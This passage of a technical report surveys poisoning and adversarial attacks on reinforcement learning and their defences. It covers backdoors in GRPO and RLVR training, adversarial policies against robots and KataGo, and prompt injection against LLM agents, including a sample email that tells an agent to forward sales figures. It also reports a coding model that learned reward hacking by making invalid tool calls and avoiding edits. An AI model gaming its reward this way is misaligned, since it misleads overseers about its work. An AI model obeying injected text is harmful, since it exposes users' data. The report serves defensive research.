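Jackson and colleagues describe no attacks by users, but their model learned to exploit flaws in how they calculated rewards. At first, they discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.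 The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A malicious user could look for similar flaws, and the tests before each release would detect the resulting behaviour only if they covered it.

### Answers from other people's machines

GRPO is easy to divide among many computers, because the machines that write the answers only have to exchange text. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a scheme in which every machine has its own model, writes answers and sends them to the others. Every machine then scores all the answers and updates its model. An attacker who joins can send any text.

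In the main experiments, three honest models with 1.5 billion parameters trained alongside one malicious participant. They used 12 answers to each prompt. The attacker's answers gave the correct result in the correct format, so the scoring software rewarded them. They also contained something that the attacker wanted the honest models to copy. Blagoev and colleagues tried four versions of the attack and two defences:

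| What the attacker taught | Success on honest models | Checking each word's likelihood | Using another model as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100 per cent within 40 updates | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Calculate that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90 per cent | Did not stop it | Attack worked at first, then faded after 50 updates |
| Load the attacker's software library | Over 50 per cent | Stopped it | Stopped it |
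| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The software library was the least successful partly because the models could often solve the problem without its functions. But it may be the most dangerous, because the attacker could leave the library harmless during training and add malicious code after the developers released the model.

### Why the harmful words earn credit

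The attack works because GRPO gives a whole answer one number. Suppose seven of the 12 answers to a prompt are correct and score 1, while the other five score 0. The average is 7/12, or 0.583, and the standard deviation is

√(7/12 × 5/12) = 0.493

Each correct answer therefore gets a credit, or advantage, of

(1 − 0.583) / 0.493 ≈ 0.85

and each wrong one gets about −1.18. The 0.85 applies to every token in a correct answer, including those of any harmful phrase inside it. Nothing in the calculation separates the words that solved the problem from the words that came along with them.

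Honest correct answers also get 0.85, but the phrase spreads because it appears only in correct answers. Suppose the attacker wrote three of the seven correct answers and put the phrase in each. Those three answers have a total credit of about 2.5. The nine honest answers include four correct and five wrong, for a total of 4 × 0.85 − 5 × 1.18, or about −2.5. On balance, the update makes answers with the phrase more likely and answers without it less likely, even though the phrase had no effect on the reward.

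The effect shrinks as the honest models improve. If eight of their nine answers are correct, the attacker's three answers receive a total credit of only about 0.9. If all nine are correct, every answer has the same score and the credit is zero. Blagoev and colleagues found that most of their attacks took longer to succeed on models with 3 billion parameters, which solved more of the problems. An attacker does best by joining early, while the honest models still make many mistakes.

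The attack's success also depends on how the machines divide the work. If they all answer the same prompts, honest answers compete with the attacker's, and the attack fails when only a very small share of the answers are malicious. If each machine answers its own prompts, the attacker controls every answer to the prompts it receives. It can then submit some wrong answers on purpose so that the poisoned ones stand out and get more credit. In tests of the false arithmetic, this arrangement remained vulnerable even when the attacker contributed a much smaller share of the work. A developer who needs outside machines should therefore have several of them answer each prompt.

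### If the developer runs every machine

Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO is essentially immune to preference poisoning when one trusted organisation runs the training. The model writes all the answers and software scores them, so there are no preference labels for an outsider to flip. They regard the attacks reported by Blagoev and colleagues as a separate problem because those attacks depend on untrusted machines.

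The argument holds for preference labels, but developers still have to get their prompts and reference answers from somewhere. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor by adding about 200 poisoned prompts to a training set, without altering the software that scored the answers. Running every machine in-house therefore protects developers against strangers' answers, but they still have to examine any prompts they download, such as a public set of mathematics problems.

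### Checking contributed work

A machine that submits answers written by hand is malicious in the cryptographic sense as well as active, because its instructions were to generate them with a model. Unlike an insincere rating, this is a breach that other participants can look for.

When all the machines have the same model, each can run it on an incoming answer and check that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. This takes much less computation than writing the answer. The check stopped the inserted phrase and the software library, both of which the model was very unlikely to write unprompted. It missed the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =".

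If the machines run different models, an answer that looks unlikely under one may simply come from another. To handle this case, Blagoev and colleagues used a separate 14-billion-parameter model as a judge and cancelled the reward of any answer it classed as wrong or suspicious. The judge let through only 1.5 per cent of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8 per cent of those with the inserted phrase. It also rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions, which would slow learning. The attackers in these tests did not try to fool the judge, so it could perform worse against attackers who do.

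Neither defence stopped the needlessly long answers. To produce them, the attacker ran the honest model 80 times on each question and submitted the longest answer that earned the full reward. Each submitted answer was correct and came entirely from the honest model, so inspecting it could not reveal that the attacker had discarded 79 others. A limit on length would reduce the damage, but it would also cut off the solutions to some problems that need long ones.

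A stricter check would also prevent the selection. A language model chooses its words using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. If everyone knows the seed and the machines perform exactly the same arithmetic, another machine can regenerate the answer and compare it word for word. But the attacker must not be able to choose the seed, or it could try 80 seeds and submit the result it liked best. The GMW compiler, which makes protocols secure against malicious parties, prevents the same trick by having the other parties contribute to each party's random numbers.

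*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a large project that verifies contributors' work. The company Prime Intellect trained a reasoning model with GRPO on computers around the world. Contributors' machines, some with ordinary consumer graphics cards, write answers with the current model. Separate machines check a compact fingerprint of the computation behind each answer, which is much faster than writing the answer, and send only verified answers to the machines that update the model. Contributors never calculate the updates themselves, so they have fewer ways to interfere than the participants in Blagoev and colleagues' scheme. However, checking that an answer came from the right model would not reveal how many other answers the contributor had discarded.

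Some projects split the model itself across machines, each of which holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attacker who holds only a middle section and sees neither the prompts nor the answers. The attacker trains a backdoored copy privately, then uses it to steer their own section during the shared training. The server in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments similarly planted a backdoor in a model it could not read. The 2026 attack was designed for fine-tuning on example answers, but the paper says it would also apply to reinforcement learning.

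Checking finished answers would not show which machine had interfered in this way. *SENTINEL* (2026) places trusted machines between the sections to compare the intermediate results with a running record of earlier ones. In its tests, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was consistently above 90 per cent. The comparison works best against interference that causes sudden changes. If an attacker shifts its section slowly towards a backdoor, the changes are harder to distinguish from those caused by learning. The method also depends on the checking machines being honest.

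## Assessing an attacker who meets the policy after training

Even if nobody interferes with a policy's training, attackers can lead the finished policy into situations where it acts badly, whether it was trained offline or online. Freezing the policy protects its parameters but also lets the attacker work against a policy that doesn't change.

If each attempt to mislead an agent has a 1 per cent chance of success and failed attempts carry no penalty, an attacker who makes 250 attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Most attackers can do better, because a frozen policy doesn't change between attempts, so whatever they learn from one failure still applies to the next.

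### False observations and real ones

In early research, the attacker could directly change what the policy observed. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested policies that played four Atari games and found that changes to the screen image could disrupt policies trained with any of three algorithms. A change designed for one policy also interfered with others trained on the same game, so an attacker could develop the attack on a separately trained policy. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that calculated changes were about ten times as effective as random noise.

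Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, object that attackers can rarely edit a policy's observations. A pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but only by doing something physically possible, such as stepping into the road, and not by altering chosen pixels. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data, but can't change anyone else's orders. Gleave added in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that someone who could write to a robot's sensors would have much easier ways to break it.

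Direct changes to observations are still worth studying. Some attackers do hack cameras, and others can get a similar effect from outside, as with the printed patch that stopped a vision-guided system from grasping objects. Engineers also use these attacks to train policies. In one method that *SAJA* (2025) describes, the policy trains against a second network that learns which false observations do the most harm. However, a policy that withstands small pixel changes in tests may still fail when a pedestrian lies down in the road, because that changes the image far more than the tests allow.

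### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

An adversarial policy is one that an attacker trains to exploit a particular policy, called the victim, by acting in the same environment. The attacker doesn't need the victim's parameters but must play against the victim many times.

In a two-player game, the next state depends on what both players do. If the victim's policy π_v is frozen, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment:

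P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

T is the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b. Averaging over the victim's actions gives P, which depends on the attacker's action but not the victim's. The attacker now has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward for winning, and can solve it with a standard algorithm such as PPO.

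Suppose a frozen policy for rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. Its opponent faces a bandit problem with three actions, and will eventually discover that paper wins 40 per cent of games and loses only 30. A policy that played each option a third of the time would have no such weakness. In larger games, nobody can calculate a policy that is safe against every opponent, so some weakness almost certainly exists, and the practical question is how much effort an attacker needs to find it.

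### Winning by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play, training against versions of each other. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps, while the adversarial policies trained for 20 million, which takes less than a day on a desktop computer.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normally trained blocker, without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and twisted its limbs into positions that made the runner fall over without touching it.

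To confirm that the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from it. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78 per cent of games, but won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker. Unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't explain the adversarial blocker's earlier success, because blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games.

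The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses immediately. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against the other two. It did worse still when the wrestlers were four-legged robots, whose position takes fewer numbers to describe. This may be because the adversary had fewer ways to confuse its victim, but Gleave told Filan that four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

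Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and the new blocker won at least as often as the first one had originally. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger policy might have been harder to exploit. Go programs play far better than any human, and they search through possible continuations before each move. Gleave expected this search to make attacks much harder, because the attacker would have to fool a program that could calculate the consequences of a bad move.

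In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but could not read its parameters. When KataGo played without search, their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

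They blocked this trick with an extra rule and repeated the attack. In its "cyclic" attack, the new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won over 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes the program much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

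The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a mistake that KataGo makes reliably. Other Go programs make the same mistake, and human experts have learned to exploit it without a computer's help. The adversary plays only legal moves, so checking that players follow the rules would not detect the attack.

### Go programs with defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to train KataGo on positions that showed the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker against the current program, then trained the program against that attacker. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

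They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | "Gift", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason | 512 | 91 per cent |
| Training on examples, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
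| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81 per cent |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the first row won 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. But all the defended programs remained vulnerable to some version of the cyclic attack, which amateurs can easily learn to avoid.

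Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. The attacker still had the advantage of moving last. The separately trained attacker beat the program with less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into it.

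KataGo remains stronger than any human in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start. A month later, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quoted the former champion Ke Jie as saying that people can beat the best programs by playing chaotically, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A livestream remark like his is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it fits what Tseng and colleagues found.

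### The attacker plans and the defender plays a game

Robots and Go programs are too complex for an attacker to calculate the best possible attack. In smaller problems this is often feasible, as McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker can interfere at four points in each step:

1. The environment enters a state, and the attacker may change it.
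2. The environment produces an observation, and the attacker may falsify it.
3. The victim chooses an action, and the attacker may replace it.
4. The environment produces a reward, and the attacker may alter it.

A list of permitted changes limits what the attacker can do at each point. The list can exclude changes that are physically impossible or too easy to notice. An empty list removes that kind of attack.

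Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat these four choices as actions in its own reinforcement learning problem. The state is a record of what has happened so far in the current step. The attacker's reward can be the victim's loss, or a point each time the victim takes an action the attacker wants.

The new problem is larger than the original, but not unmanageably so. In a grid of 100 squares with five actions and three possible rewards, the attacker has to consider

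100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 100 × 5 + 100 × 100 × 5 × 3 = 210,100

situations at each step, which is easy for an ordinary computer. In general, the time needed to find the best attack grows only polynomially with the size of the original problem and the victim's policy. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can learn the attack by trial and error instead. Polynomial growth is little help in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so attackers there settle for any attack that works.

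The defender's problem is harder because the defender has to commit to a policy first, and the attacker can then choose the best attack on it. The defender wants the policy π that achieves

max_π min_{ν ∈ BR(π)} V(π, ν)

where BR(π) is the set of attacks that are best for the attacker against π, and V(π, ν) is the reward the defender gets under attack ν. McMahan and colleagues prove that even finding a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. False observations are the main difficulty. If a sensor reports square 3, the agent may really be in square 7, and it may have to use the whole history of its readings to judge which is more likely.

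If the agent can always see the true state, the defender can plan backwards from the last step. For each action, the defender works out the attacker's best response, then picks the action with the best result after that response. The defender then uses the values from this step to plan the step before it. This takes polynomial time when there are finitely many possible rewards.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate both problems with a 10 by 10 grid. The agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step that ends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible total is 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unguarded regions. An agent that ignored this threat scored −100 when the attacker falsified its observations, −160 when the attacker replaced its actions, and 0 when the attacker moved it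 around. The defended agent still scored 3 by taking a route between the two regions, because this safe route was equally short and the defender knew where attacks were possible. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that even the best defence may be of little use against a very powerful attacker.

### Text written by strangers

A language-model agent that reads email or browses the web works in an environment that strangers can write to. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and an attacker has sent an email saying that the summary is finished and the next task is to forward the company's sales figures to an outside address. This attack is called an indirect prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent obeys.

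*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) models this as a change to the agent's observations. But the attacker doesn't need access to the agent's inputs, because the agent accurately reads a real email in its inbox. Sending the email is an action in a shared environment, like lying down in front of the runner. The email attacker has far more freedom than a robot whose joints can only bend so far, because an email can contain any text.

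Refusing to continue is a poor defence. A model can decline when a user asks for something harmful, but here the user's request is legitimate, and the agent may need other information from the email that contains the attack. In one test by He and colleagues, an agent protected by PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious documents, almost never obeyed the attacker but completed only 16 per cent of its users' tasks.

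Attackers can also train against a frozen language model. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. The attacker succeeded 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that resisted every prewritten attack in the same test. Other attackers rewrite their text after each failure. In a test by He and colleagues, one such method succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with up to 248 attempts per task.

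### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers also use attacking models. They collect the attacks that work, then retrain the agent to resist them. In three of four tests, however, He and colleagues found that a larger collection produced a less safe agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* brought the result to wider attention in November 2026.

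He and colleagues compared the PISmith attacker with an older one, RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. They used the attacks collected from each to retrain two small models, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating correct behaviour. They then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 different tasks. The table shows how many of those tasks the most successful kind hijacked.

| Model and retraining method | Attacks collected: RL-Hammer | Attacks collected: PISmith | Tasks hijacked: RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked: PISmith |
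|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 | 8 |

The result depends mostly on the first row. Differences of one or two tasks out of 40 could easily be due to chance, and the two collections for Llama-8B were almost the same size, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of more attacks. Help Net Security also notes that the 40 tasks were ones on which simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment therefore shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually produces a worse one.

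The likely explanation is that the attacking model repeats itself. Once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming the user's task is finished, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, and the RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

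He et al. built an attacker that earns extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy it hasn't found before. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. After retraining on these attacks, the agent lost 8 of the 40 tasks when retrained with reinforcement learning and 1 when retrained with imitation. The collection's large size therefore didn't prevent retraining from working when the attacks were varied, although the collections also differed in other ways. The complete system, which adds a new retraining method, reduced hijacked tasks on GPT-OSS-20B from 37 to 4. The attacker in these tests used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often.

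Training an attacker against several victims may also make its attacks more varied. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an attacker trained against nine frozen models learned to look for each model's weakness instead of using one attack on all of them.

### Should the policy go on learning?

Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults, but a frozen policy never learns from its defeats. In his interview with Filan, Gleave compared attacking such a policy to playing chess repeatedly against someone who forgets every game. The attacker eventually finds a stupid move that the player makes every time.

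A policy that kept learning could correct the mistake, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while the attacker is still searching for an exploit. The update would have to be fast. The robots had trained for hundreds of millions of steps, and Gleave pointed out that a policy could lose many games before it gained even a million more.

Learning from an attacker also lets the attacker influence training. If the rock-paper-scissors policy kept learning, an opponent who always played paper would soon teach it to play scissors more often. The opponent could then switch to rock. An attacker who understands how the policy learns can lose some games on purpose to create a weakness that the frozen policy never had. This is poisoning through ordinary play, and it requires no access to the rewards or the training data.

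Retraining can weaken a policy even when no attacker has tampered with it. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner only against the adversarial blocker, it lost the ability to beat a normal one. Mixing in normal games reduced the problem, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. Updates can also weaken language models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one release resisted attacks better than its predecessor, but that a minor update then made the model easier to attack than either earlier version.

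Developers can keep the policy from learning from strangers by training it in private against their own attacker. In GPT-Red, attackers and defenders trained together, so the attackers had to find new methods as the defenders improved. Attackers trained without this competition did well mainly against the defender they had trained against. Outsiders can't poison this private training just by playing against the released policy, but the policy learns to resist only the attacks that the developers' attacker finds.

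## Choosing a training schedule, defending it and testing the defence

Private training keeps outsiders out of the training loop, but most developers eventually want to learn from their users. They then must decide how often to update the policy, who may contribute and how much, what to check before each update, which learning algorithm to use and what to release. The order of these decisions matters because the schedule determines the time available for checks, and the limits on contributors determine which guarantees an algorithm can give.

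### How often to update

A slow schedule mainly hinders outsiders who learn by trial and error. Suppose a user needs 20 attempts to find ratings that change a model's behaviour, and sees the result of each attempt only at the next release. If a new version appears every five hours, as with Cursor's programming model, the user finishes in about four days, compared with 20 months if releases are monthly. A slow schedule also gives engineers time to inspect the data and makes it harder for an observer to learn about one person by comparing releases.

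The delay also has two drawbacks for the operator. First, if a poisoned version goes out on the first of the month, it may stay in use until the next release. Operators can avoid most of this harm by keeping earlier versions ready, so that they can withdraw a bad policy within minutes. The second drawback, which they can't avoid, is that a policy that stays fixed for a month is easier to copy and gives opponents a month to train against it.

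Batching makes it easier for an insider to tamper with the log, because the whole log sits in storage before training starts. The news site could hash the record of each visit as it happens and keep the hashes where the insider can't alter them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the record, so the insider couldn't change a record without leaving a mismatch. A commitment in secure computation works in a similar way. Hashing doesn't stop the user with fifty accounts, because that user's clicks are already false when the site records them.

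A slow schedule need not make learning much worse. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm in which several agents share a policy. An agent asks for an update only when it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. For a site with two articles and a million visits, this allows at most 38 updates, yet regret still grows at close to the best possible rate. However, the gaps between updates keep growing, and the last one may cover half of all visits. That suits a stable environment, but a news site's readers may change their tastes during a long gap.

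### Who may contribute, and how much

Suppose a company trains on 100,000 ratings a day, and one person controls 50 accounts that submit 20 ratings each. That person supplies 1,000 ratings, or 1 per cent of the day's batch. If the company accepts at most two ratings per account and still collects 100,000 ratings, the person supplies 100 of them, or 0.1 per cent.

The cap works only if the attacker's accounts submit more ratings than other people's. Suppose the other 99,000 ratings came from 4,950 honest accounts that also gave 20 each. The cap would reduce these to 9,900 and the attacker's to 100, so the batch would shrink to a tenth of its size and the attacker would still supply 1 per cent of it. The company should therefore check how many ratings an ordinary account submits before it sets a cap. Even a well-chosen cap discards data from the most active users, who may know the product best.

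If accounts are cheap, the cap achieves little. The attacker needs 500 accounts instead of 50 to supply 1,000 ratings, which costs an extra $45 at ten cents an account. Security researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Anthropic's count of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns suggests that such attacks are practical on a large scale. The company has to tie the limit to something hard to duplicate, such as a paid subscription or months of normal use. Any such requirement excludes some honest people, and verifying identities creates a new store of private data.

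The share of the whole batch can also be misleading, because 0.1 per cent of the batch could supply most of what a model learns in a day about a rarely used software library. A company could apply a separate limit to each subject and wait to train on a subject until enough unrelated accounts have rated answers about it. The model would then learn about unusual subjects more slowly.

### What to check before an update

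Most developers test a new policy's average performance before releasing it. This catches clumsy attacks but is a weak defence against careful ones. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one test case in 10,000, a policy that fails every time the trigger appears loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If the test never includes the trigger, the backdoor doesn't affect the measured accuracy at all.

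Random variation between games can hide much larger losses. In *COPA*, a 2022 paper on defences with guarantees, Wu, Li and colleagues tested an ordinary policy on 20 games of the video game Breakout, and it averaged 98 points with a standard deviation of 117. That average has a standard error of about 26 points, so a policy whose true average was a quarter lower could easily pass the same test.

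Engineers learn more by measuring how much each group of contributors has changed the policy. They can train a second copy without one group's data and compare the two on individual subjects or situations. If removing 0.1 per cent of the ratings reverses the model's advice about a software library, someone should read those ratings. Each comparison takes another training run, so for a large model this is practical only for groups the engineers already suspect.

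They can also look for odd statistics in the data, but an attacker who knows the test can stay just inside its limits. Suppose the news site updates nightly and shows article A 5,000 times a day, expecting 600 clicks with a standard deviation of 23. If the site investigates any day that is more than 46 clicks from normal, the insider can delete 46 clicks on a typical day without triggering an investigation. This lowers A's click rate by only 0.9 percentage points, which is not enough to close the four-point gap and put B ahead.

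If the attacker repeated the attack every night, a check on the monthly total could reveal it. Over 30 days the site would be missing 1,380 clicks, about 11 times the variation it would expect by chance. The site would need a trustworthy figure for A's normal click rate, and the check can't distinguish an attack from a real decline in readers' interest.

False clicks are much harder to detect on articles that are rarely shown. If the site shows B only 50 times, the expected number of clicks is four. Three false clicks raise B's rate to 14 per cent, which is higher than A's but still within normal variation. Statistical checks are therefore least useful where data are scarce, which is also where an attacker needs the fewest changes.

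For larger problems, Qiu and colleagues argue that an attacker can avoid detection by concentrating changes on a few influential records, because small changes to every record shift the statistics of the whole dataset. They did not test this, and concentrating the changes could help a defender, who could inspect the records with the highest TD errors first. Honest records of rare events also have high TD errors, so deleting every record with a high TD error would remove some of the most useful data.

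### Poison that acts after the test

Many developers train a policy offline and then fine-tune it by letting it keep learning online. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang show that a poisoned dataset can produce a policy that performs normally after offline training but gets worse when it starts to learn online.

Suppose, for example, that a robot has three actions, worth 8, 2 and 1, and only the first appears in the dataset. A pessimistic offline algorithm might estimate their values at 8, 0 and 0. If false rewards raise all the estimates by 9, to 17, 9 and 9, the robot still prefers the first action and performs as well as before. When it goes online, accurate rewards bring the first estimate back down to 8. The other two estimates are still 9, so the robot has to try both actions to discover that they are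 worse. A real robot can move its joints in many ways that the dataset never recorded, so correcting its estimates can take a long time.

Yu and colleagues changed the rewards in 2 per cent of the records for three simulated robots. They chose the changes by training their own copy of the learner, without access to the victim's. In Walker2D, the poisoned policy's return fell from 3,800 to 2,500 during fine-tuning, while an unpoisoned policy's stayed between about 3,200 and 4,000. In Hopper, the drop was smaller, from 3,000 to 2,600. Adding the same amount to each selected reward did almost no harm. The robots eventually recover because the online data are clean, but a temporary failure in a real car could still cause a crash.

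Yu and colleagues measured offline performance by running the frozen policy live, so a live trial of that policy would not have revealed the problem. Engineers who plan to fine-tune a policy should therefore rehearse the fine-tuning in a simulator, and keep the frozen version available in case the actual fine-tuning goes wrong. They should also check individual rewards for impossible values. Normal rewards in Hopper range from 0 to 6, and the attack could change one by as much as 5, so this simple check might catch many of the altered records.

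### Learning from contributors who may lie

A participant is "Byzantine" if it may fail or lie in any way. Chen and colleagues consider a server that learns from many agents, some of them Byzantine, who can collude and report any amount of invented data. Their guarantee therefore covers input substitution, which a maliciously secure protocol does not prevent, but it assumes an honest server.

Suppose ten newspapers pool their data on article A, and the server assumes that at most one of them is lying. Eight report 1,000 showings each and a ninth reports 5,000, all with a click rate of 12 per cent. The tenth falsely claims 100,000 showings and a rate of 7 per cent. If the server simply adds everything up, A's rate comes to 7.6 per cent, which is lower than B's 8 per cent. The method that Chen and colleagues propose works differently:

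1. It limits the size of the largest reports. With one suspected liar, it treats the two largest as if they were no bigger than the third largest, so every newspaper now counts as 1,000 showings.
2. It puts a margin of error around each reported rate. Here the margin is about 5.5 percentage points either way.
3. It finds the largest group of reports whose ranges all overlap.
4. It averages the reports in that group, weighted by their reduced sizes.

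The liar's range overlaps with the others, so the server keeps its report, but it now counts as only one of ten equal reports, and the average comes to 11.5 per cent. If the liar had claimed a rate of zero, its range would not have overlapped with the others and the server would have ignored it.

The size limit wastes 4,000 honest showings from the ninth newspaper. Chen and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because the server can't distinguish a large honest contributor from a large dishonest one.

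If the records were anonymous and a tenth of them were false, collecting more data would never remove the error they caused. When the server knows who supplied each record, the margins narrow as honest contributors gather more data, so a liar has to stay close to the truth to be included. With 100,000 showings from each newspaper, one liar could move the average by only about 0.1 percentage points.

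For online training, Chen and colleagues use these estimates in a learning algorithm with a bonus for exploration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret of the honest agents is at most

(1 + α√m) H² S √(AmK)

Here m is the number of agents, α is the share that are dishonest, and K is the number of episodes each agent runs. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the length of an episode. If 10 per cent of agents are dishonest, the factor in brackets is 2 for 100 agents and 11 for 10,000, compared with 1 if all agents are honest.

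This guarantee holds only if at most about a third of the agents are dishonest. With 1,000 honest accounts, an attacker could break it by registering slightly more than 500, so it offers no protection if accounts are easy to create. The honest agents must also all face the same environment. If an honest newspaper's readers have unusual tastes, the server might mistake it for a dishonest agent and discard its data.

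The offline version is pessimistic, giving an action the lowest possible value unless enough contributors have tried it. With 20 hospitals, of which two may be dishonest, at least five must have recorded a treatment for a given kind of patient before the algorithm will consider it, so a good treatment that only four use would be excluded. Where coverage is sufficient, the loss shrinks towards zero as honest hospitals add data. Both versions work only for finite tables of states and actions, and Chen and colleagues leave extending them to methods such as neural networks as an open problem.

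### Certificates for a fixed dataset

A certified defence calculates how much poisoning a policy trained on a particular dataset can withstand. *COPA* sorts the recorded trajectories into groups, typically 50, and trains a separate policy on each. The policies vote on every action. A trajectory's group depends only on its own content, so adding or deleting one trajectory can change only one policy.

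Suppose 36 policies vote to brake and 14 vote to accelerate. An attacker who controls ten of the policies that voted to brake can make the result 26 to 24, but the car still brakes. Controlling an eleventh would produce a tie. The certificate therefore guarantees that adding or deleting any ten trajectories could not change the decision in this situation. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes one from its group and may add another to a different group.

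Even a unanimous vote can withstand only about 25 changes, because that is half the number of policies. Wu and colleagues report that the most changes their method could tolerate equalled about 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 trajectories for the game Freeway and 0.01 per cent of the 209,049 for Breakout. More groups would raise the limit but leave each policy with less data.

The method can also count votes from the last few steps. This made decisions more secure in Freeway, where the right action rarely changes. But in a driving simulation, voting over four steps reduced the score from 29 to 13, apparently because the car couldn't change its decisions quickly enough. Voting also takes time. With 50 policies and the most elaborate voting scheme, an episode of Freeway took 79 seconds instead of 2.5.

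COPA can also certify a minimum total reward by searching through every sequence of actions the attacker could cause. This works only if the environment is deterministic. The number of sequences grows so fast that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

A certificate for an action guarantees only that the clean dataset would have led to the same action, not that the action is right. Certification could still be useful while the policy is running, because a car could slow down or alert its driver whenever the vote is too close to certify.

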